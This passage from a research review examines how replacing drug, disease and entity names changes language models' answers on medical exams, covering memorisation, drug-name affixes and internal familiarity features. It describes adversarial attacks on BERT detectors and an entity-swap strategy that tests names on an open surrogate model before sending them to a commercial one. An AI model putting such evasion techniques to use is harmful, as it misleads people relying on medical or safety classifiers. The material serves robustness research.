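Na and colleagues tested the attack on BERT models trained for different detection tasks, using 1,000 texts from each dataset. It succeeded on 54.6% and 43.3% of texts in two datasets of sensitive information, but on only 5.1% and 0.7% in two spam datasets. The strongest competing attack, with up to 10 queries, succeeded on 4.1% and 10.0% of the sensitive information texts and 1.1% and 0.2% of the spam texts. Access to a related dataset can therefore help an attacker more than ten queries would on some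 tasks, but hardly at all on others.

It is less clear how much the surrogate contributes. In a test on toxic comments, increasing its influence on the new words raised the ASR only slightly. Keeping less of the original text also raised the ASR, but much of the meaning was lost. Much of the effect may therefore come from rewriting half the text. In a small human check, the altered texts usually kept their correct label. In one of the sensitive-information datasets, evaluators labelled 82% of altered texts correctly, compared with 84% of the originals.

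Q-FAKER doesn't suit entity swaps, because rewriting half of an exam question could change the patient's history and the correct answer. But an attacker could still use a surrogate, testing names on an open medical model without paying per call, then sending only the most successful ones to a commercial model. This would work only if the same names caused errors in both models on the same questions. The overlap that Xian and colleagues found is weak evidence for this, because every model was tested on the same distant names. A direct test would take the names that succeed on one model, try each once on another, and compare the ASR with that of random names.

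## 2024-2026: Memorised tests, word parts and what models know about a name

The 2024 attacks showed how often replacing a name changes a model's answer, but not why. Later work offers three main explanations. A model may have memorised the test questions, so that an altered question no longer matches what it learned. It may infer a drug's effect from part of its name, such as "-olol". Or it may process names it recognises differently from names it doesn't.

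### Brand names in exam questions

Gallifant and colleagues studied memorization with a dataset called RABBITS. Medical exams mostly use generic drug names, so the team replaced these with brand names and compared the models' accuracy on the two versions. Automatic replacement made mistakes, such as putting the brand name of a skin preparation in a question where the patient receives the drug intravenously. Two physicians therefore reviewed the questions and removed those that no longer made sense, which left 378 from MedQA and 348 from MedMCQA.

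The table shows the percentage of correct answers for some of the larger and newer models, first with generic names and then with brand names.

| Model | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 60.9 → 55.0 | 59.2 → 52.9 |
| Llama-3-70B | 75.1 → 72.8 | 78.2 → 66.7 |
| Qwen2-72B | 75.4 → 74.1 | 77.9 → 71.6 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 85.7 → 83.3 | 86.5 → 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 90.2 → 88.4 | 90.5 → 86.5 |

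Accuracy fell by about 4 points on average across the 23 models, all from 2024 or earlier. Some of the figures for commercial models look doubtful. GPT-3.5 averages 97% on the original questions, ahead of GPT-4o at 90%, but Xian and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered fewer than half of their drug questions correctly.

When Gallifant and colleagues gave the models a separate multiple-choice test on matching brand and generic drug names, the larger models scored over 97%. Unfamiliarity with the brand names therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a model that can match two names when asked may still fail to do so in the middle of a patient's history.

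### Whether the models had memorized the tests

Gallifant and colleagues suggest that contamination is a likely source of the problem. To measure it, they split each question into overlapping runs of eight tokens and searched for these runs in Dolma, an open training dataset of 3.1 trillion tokens. They reported contamination of 99.2% for the MedQA test questions and 34.1% for those in MedMCQA.

They do not state how many eight-token runs had to match before a question counted as contaminated. If one was enough, the length of the questions could explain the difference. Medical exams reuse stock phrases, such as "comes to the physician because of", and long questions contain more of them. Suppose 4.2% of all eight-token runs occur somewhere in Dolma by coincidence. A 120-token question has 113 runs, so the chance of at least one match is 1 − 0.958^113, or 99.2%. For a 17-token question, which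 has 10 runs, the chance is 35%. The reported figures could therefore arise even if Dolma contained none of the questions in full.

Models lost more accuracy on MedMCQA, the less contaminated test. The loss should have been larger on the more contaminated test if models lose accuracy because a new name no longer matches a memorized question. Gallifant and colleagues nevertheless regard contamination as the likely reason for the difference. Their reasoning could be that a model that has memorized a question thoroughly still recognizes it after one name changes. But contamination could then explain either a larger or a smaller loss, which makes the explanation hard to test with these data.

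They also tested an OLMo model trained only on Dolma. Its score did not drop on MedQA but dropped by 3 points, about 10 questions, on MedMCQA. The MedQA result is not very informative, because the model answered only 31% of those questions correctly, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A model that had memorized nearly all the questions with their answers should have done much better.

The best evidence for memorization comes from models fine-tuned to do well on medical benchmarks. Llama-3-8B lost 7 points when brand names replaced generic ones, while two fine-tuned versions lost 14 and 15 points. The fine-tuned versions had scored 20 to 25 points higher than Llama-3-8B on the original questions, so a large part of that gain disappeared when the names changed. They may have memorized questions, or learned medicine from texts that rarely use brand names.

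A comparison within one exam would separate these possibilities better. Researchers could write new questions in the same style after a model's training ended, then make the same brand-name swaps in old and new questions. If the model had memorized the old questions, its score should fall more on those. *ColdDDI* (2026) includes a related control for models fine-tuned to predict whether two drugs interact. It replaces both drug names with up to three synonyms and leaves the rest of the prompt unchanged. A large drop in performance would mean that the model relied on the exact spelling of a name.

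### The ending of a drug's name

Many generic drug names contain a standard part, or affix, that indicates the type of drug. Names ending in "-olol" usually belong to beta blockers and names ending in "-cillin" to penicillin antibiotics. A model can therefore produce a plausible statement about a drug from the affix alone.

Mo, Yang and colleagues tested this in *What's in a Name? Morphological Shortcuts by LLMs in Pharmacology* (2026), using invented drug names such as "dimicillin", which joins a nonsense stem to a real affix. They asked ten models what each drug was, with "non-existent drug" among the options. The newest commercial models were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 mini, and the open ones included Olmo 3 and MedGemma 1.5. Models chose the definition that fitted the affix more often for names like "dimicillin" than for complete nonsense like "dimiglimto", and larger models did so more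 than small ones. Asking the models to reason before answering reduced the errors but made them reject a few more real drugs.

To find out how much models rely on affixes for real drugs, Mo and colleagues made four versions of each name. The first letter of each label below shows whether the stem is real (R) or nonsense (N), and the second shows the same for the affix. The probabilities are invented and represent a model's chance of choosing the correct definition.

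| Version | Example | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| RR | ampicillin | 0.9 |
| NR | dimicillin | 0.7 |
| RN | ampiglimto | 0.3 |
| NN | dimiglimto | 0.2 |

The total signal is p_RR − p_NN, or 0.7. Three scores divide it by source:

affix score = (p_NR − p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.5 ÷ 0.7 = 0.71

stem score = (p_RN − p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14

whole-name score = (p_RR − p_NR − p_RN + p_NN) ÷ (p_RR − p_NN) = 0.1 ÷ 0.7 = 0.14

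The whole-name score measures what the model gains only when the correct stem and affix occur together. In this example, most of the signal comes from "-cillin", so the drug would count as affix-driven.

Mo and colleagues repeated the calculation with ten sets of nonsense parts for each of 653 drugs. They classed a drug as having no clear signal if the average total signal minus its standard deviation was 0.1 or less. Otherwise they assigned it to the source with the highest score, or called it mixed if the lead was under 0.1. The two tasks were choosing a definition and answering yes or no to whether the drug suits a given condition. The table shows the share of drugs in each group for two models with 7 billion parameters.

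| Main source | Olmo 3, definition | Olmo 3, yes or no | Qwen2.5, definition | Qwen2.5, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clear signal | 59% | 51% | 38% | 40% |
| Affix | 18% | 12% | 32% | 17% |
| Whole name | 18% | 26% | 24% | 29% |
| Stem | 2% | 5% | 1% | 9% |
| Mixed | 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Ai2's *When a model reads a drug's class from its name* (2026) presents the same study, so it is not independent confirmation. Ai2, which developed Olmo 3, names Kaijie Mo as the study's leader and gives the same ranges, 51–59% with little sign of drug-specific knowledge and 12–18% driven by affixes. The Qwen2.5 results show that the proportions differ between models.

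A drug can also show "no clear signal" even if the model has learned about it, because a model that accepts any string as a drug gives real and invented names similar probabilities. For example, 73% of drugs fell into this group when Meditron, a medical model, answered the yes-or-no questions, yet its written answers treated 83% of those drugs as real medicines. In the definition task, the researchers also shuffled the answer options between variants. If a model tends to pick certain letters, shuffling makes its probabilities less consistent and moves more drugs into the group with no clear signal.

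The Olmo 3 training data are public, so Mo and colleagues could count how often each drug name occurs in them. Ai2 reports that answers depended more on the affix for rarer drugs. This held in the definition task, though the correlation with frequency was weak (−0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1). For the yes-or-no questions it was −0.06 and not statistically significant. In both tasks, the whole-name score rose slightly with frequency. These results are consistent with models falling back on affixes for drugs they have rarely seen, but they do not show that rarity causes this.

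Some errors would matter to a patient. Olmo 3 described antazoline, an antihistamine, as working like naphazoline, a decongestant with the same ending. The models' explanations also rarely mentioned the affix, even when the models had used it. In a sample of 70 affix-driven drugs, Olmo 3 chose the correct definition 56 times but mentioned the affix in only three of its explanations.

### Chinese medicines and unnamed diseases

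Li, Cai and colleagues (2025) examined another way names can mislead in *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* New Snow Tablets, a traditional Chinese medicine, contain no snow. The researchers asked eight models to list the ingredients of 220 such medicines from the official Chinese pharmacopoeia. Every model got most of the lists wrong. The models often took an ingredient from the medicine's name and then added common herbs. One model listed licorice for 153 medicines, although only 55 contain it.

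In a second test, the models had to say whether a list of ingredients was correct. Li and colleagues had replaced half of the ingredients in half of the lists. The models were right about 50% of the time, no better than answering "yes" every time. A general-purpose Llama 3 model reached 82% when given relevant entries from the pharmacopoeia. Since the correct lists came from the same book, that score reflects how well the model can use a reference rather than how much it knows.

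The errors suggest that models rely on names when they lack knowledge, but Li and colleagues did not change any names to confirm this. A simpler explanation for the overuse of licorice is that it is the most common ingredient, so a model that has to guess will often be right to include it. The models were small or old, and included GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1.

Another test removed the name altogether. In *How Well Do LLMs Understand Drug Mechanisms?*, Mohan and Karaletsos (2025) asked GPT-4o to explain how a drug acts on a disease, or to say that the drug does not treat it. One version of the prompt named the disease. Another called it "a new disease" and described it through the proteins or processes directly linked to it. A third gave both the name and the description.

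| Disease in the prompt | Correct on 1,000 true pairs | Correct on 1,000 false pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name only | 85% | 98% |
| Description only | 89% | 97% |
| Name and description | 90% | 97% |

Removing the name did not reduce accuracy on the true pairs, but the comparison between the first two rows is unfair because the description contains hints. In the last two rows, which both include the description, adding the name improved accuracy by only one point. This is some evidence that GPT-4o does not depend strongly on disease names. However, the prompt still contained the drug's name, and GPT-4o could often have worked out the disease from it. An answer for a true pair also counted as correct if the model gave any mechanism at all.

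### Features that mark a name as known

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked inside models for signs that they recognize a name. They used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that express a model's internal state as a combination of a few directions from a long list. These directions are called features, and many of them respond to one identifiable kind of input.

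They first asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about it, and as unknown if every answer was wrong. For each feature, they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the name:

score = share of known entities that activate the feature − share of unknown entities that activate it

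A feature that is active for 80% of known entities and 10% of unknown ones has a score of 0.7. Subtracting in the opposite order finds features that mark unknown entities. To find a general feature, they chose the one with the highest minimum score across the four entity types. The name "Michael Jordan" activated the known-entity feature, while the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the unknown-entity feature.

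They then changed the internal state while the model was answering:

new state = old state + α × d

Here d is the feature's direction and α sets the strength of the change. Strengthening the unknown-entity feature made the 2-billion-parameter Gemma model decline to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown entities, as well as a question about a famous player. Strengthening the known-entity feature had a smaller effect on refusals but led the model to invent facts about a player who does not exist. The effects were similar but weaker in the larger Gemma 2 model and in Llama 3.1.

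Newer models contain similar signals. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, trained simple classifiers on the internal states of twelve models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3. The classifiers could distinguish real Polish people and places from invented ones in every model family. In Gemma-4-12B, shifting the internal state one way along a familiarity direction raised refusals about well-known entities from 24% to 100%, and shifting it the other way lowered refusals about unknown entities from 73% to zero. The other models hardly ever refused, so a model can have a signal for unfamiliar names without using it to decline a question.

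Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied whole statements instead of names. In 16 open models, they found separate signals for statements that were true, false or neither. The last group included claims about invented drugs, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". Since invented names set that group apart, its signal may partly reflect how unfamiliar the names are.

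### Whether models use these features

A large artificial change to a feature can alter a model's behaviour even if the model does not normally depend on that feature. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, therefore repeated the Gemma 2 experiment with smaller changes. With the original method, the share of questions the model refused to answer rose from 33% to 79%. When they instead set the unknown-entity feature to a high value that also occurs with ordinary inputs, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance.

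They also exchanged feature values between matched questions. Gemma's refusal rate was 27.7 percentage points higher for questions about unknown entities than for those about known ones. If the feature fully caused that difference, copying its value from a question about an unknown entity into the matching question about a known one should raise refusals by the same amount. It raised them by about 3 points, or 12% of the difference, which again could be chance.

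Che and Li tested a broader measure, the direction given by the difference between a model's average internal states for known and unknown entities. In Llama 3.1, copying the values along this direction from unknown entities to known ones reproduced 89% of the difference in refusals, but the reverse change removed only 7%. In Gemma the figures were 27% and 61%. Llama may therefore also carry this information elsewhere, so that refusals persist when the values along this direction change.

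One of their experiments is close to an entity swap. They asked 500 questions twice, once with an entity's common name and once with a rarer one, such as "BFP4F" for the video game *Battlefield Play4Free*. The common names raised accuracy by 11.2 points. Che and Li then kept the rare name in the question but copied part of the model's internal state from the version with the common name:

| Copied from the common name | Change in accuracy |
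|---|---|
| Entire state at the last token of the name | +10.6 points |
| Known-entity feature only | −0.2 points |

The state at the end of the name therefore contains nearly everything that makes the common name more helpful, but the known-entity feature does not carry this information. Mo and colleagues also found that information from a drug's affix collects at the last token of the name, in roughly the second to tenth layers. Both results suggest that a name's effect passes into the rest of the model from the end of the name, though they come from different models and tasks.

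### What each explanation predicts for a swap

The explanations make different predictions about which replacement names should cause the most errors:

| Explanation | Another name for the same thing | Distractor near the key | Distractor far from the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized test | Harmful on questions seen in training | Same effect as a distant name | Same effect as a near name |
| Word parts | Harmful if the new name lacks the usual affix | Harmful if it shares the key's affix | Rarely harmful |
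| Recognition | Harmful if the new name is less familiar | Depends on familiarity, not distance | Depends on familiarity, not distance |

All three explanations predict the losses in RABBITS, because a brand name changes the memorised text, usually lacks the standard affix, and is rarer than the generic name. Replacing brand names with generic ones would distinguish the explanations better, since memorisation predicts another loss while the other two predict an improvement. The RABBITS questions allowed only 29 replacements in that direction, too few for a useful test.

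In the 2024 distractor swaps, names close to the correct answer worked better than distant ones. This is evidence against memorisation as the main explanation, because any new distractor, close or distant, changes the memorised question. Whether a model recognises a name does not explain the advantage either, unless the close names also happened to differ from the distant ones in familiarity.

Word parts could explain the advantage for drugs, since drugs that share an affix usually have similar uses and should lie close together in a medical embedding. But the advantage was more than twice as large for diseases, whose names have no comparable system of standard affixes. Partial knowledge could explain both results, because a model that has learned what kind of drug or disease a name refers to, but few details, will struggle to tell the correct answer from a similar distractor. Olmo 3 showed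 no clear signal for many drugs, which fits this explanation, but Mo and colleagues did not test it by swapping distractors.

Researchers could test the role of affixes by comparing replacement drugs at the same distance from the correct answer, some that share its affix and some that don't. Physicians would again have to rule out replacements that are also correct, such as atenolol when the correct answer is metoprolol.

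None of the studies of recognition features examined adversarial distractors, so a link between the two remains a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by repeating the 2024 attack on an open model such as Gemma-4-12B and recording its familiarity signal for every name they try. If distant names succeed because they are obscure, the signal should be weaker for names that change the answer than for equally distant names that do not. Since the single feature accounted for none of the benefit of common names in Che and Li's experiment, researchers should also copy the entire state at the end of the original distractor into the altered question and check whether the correct answer returns.
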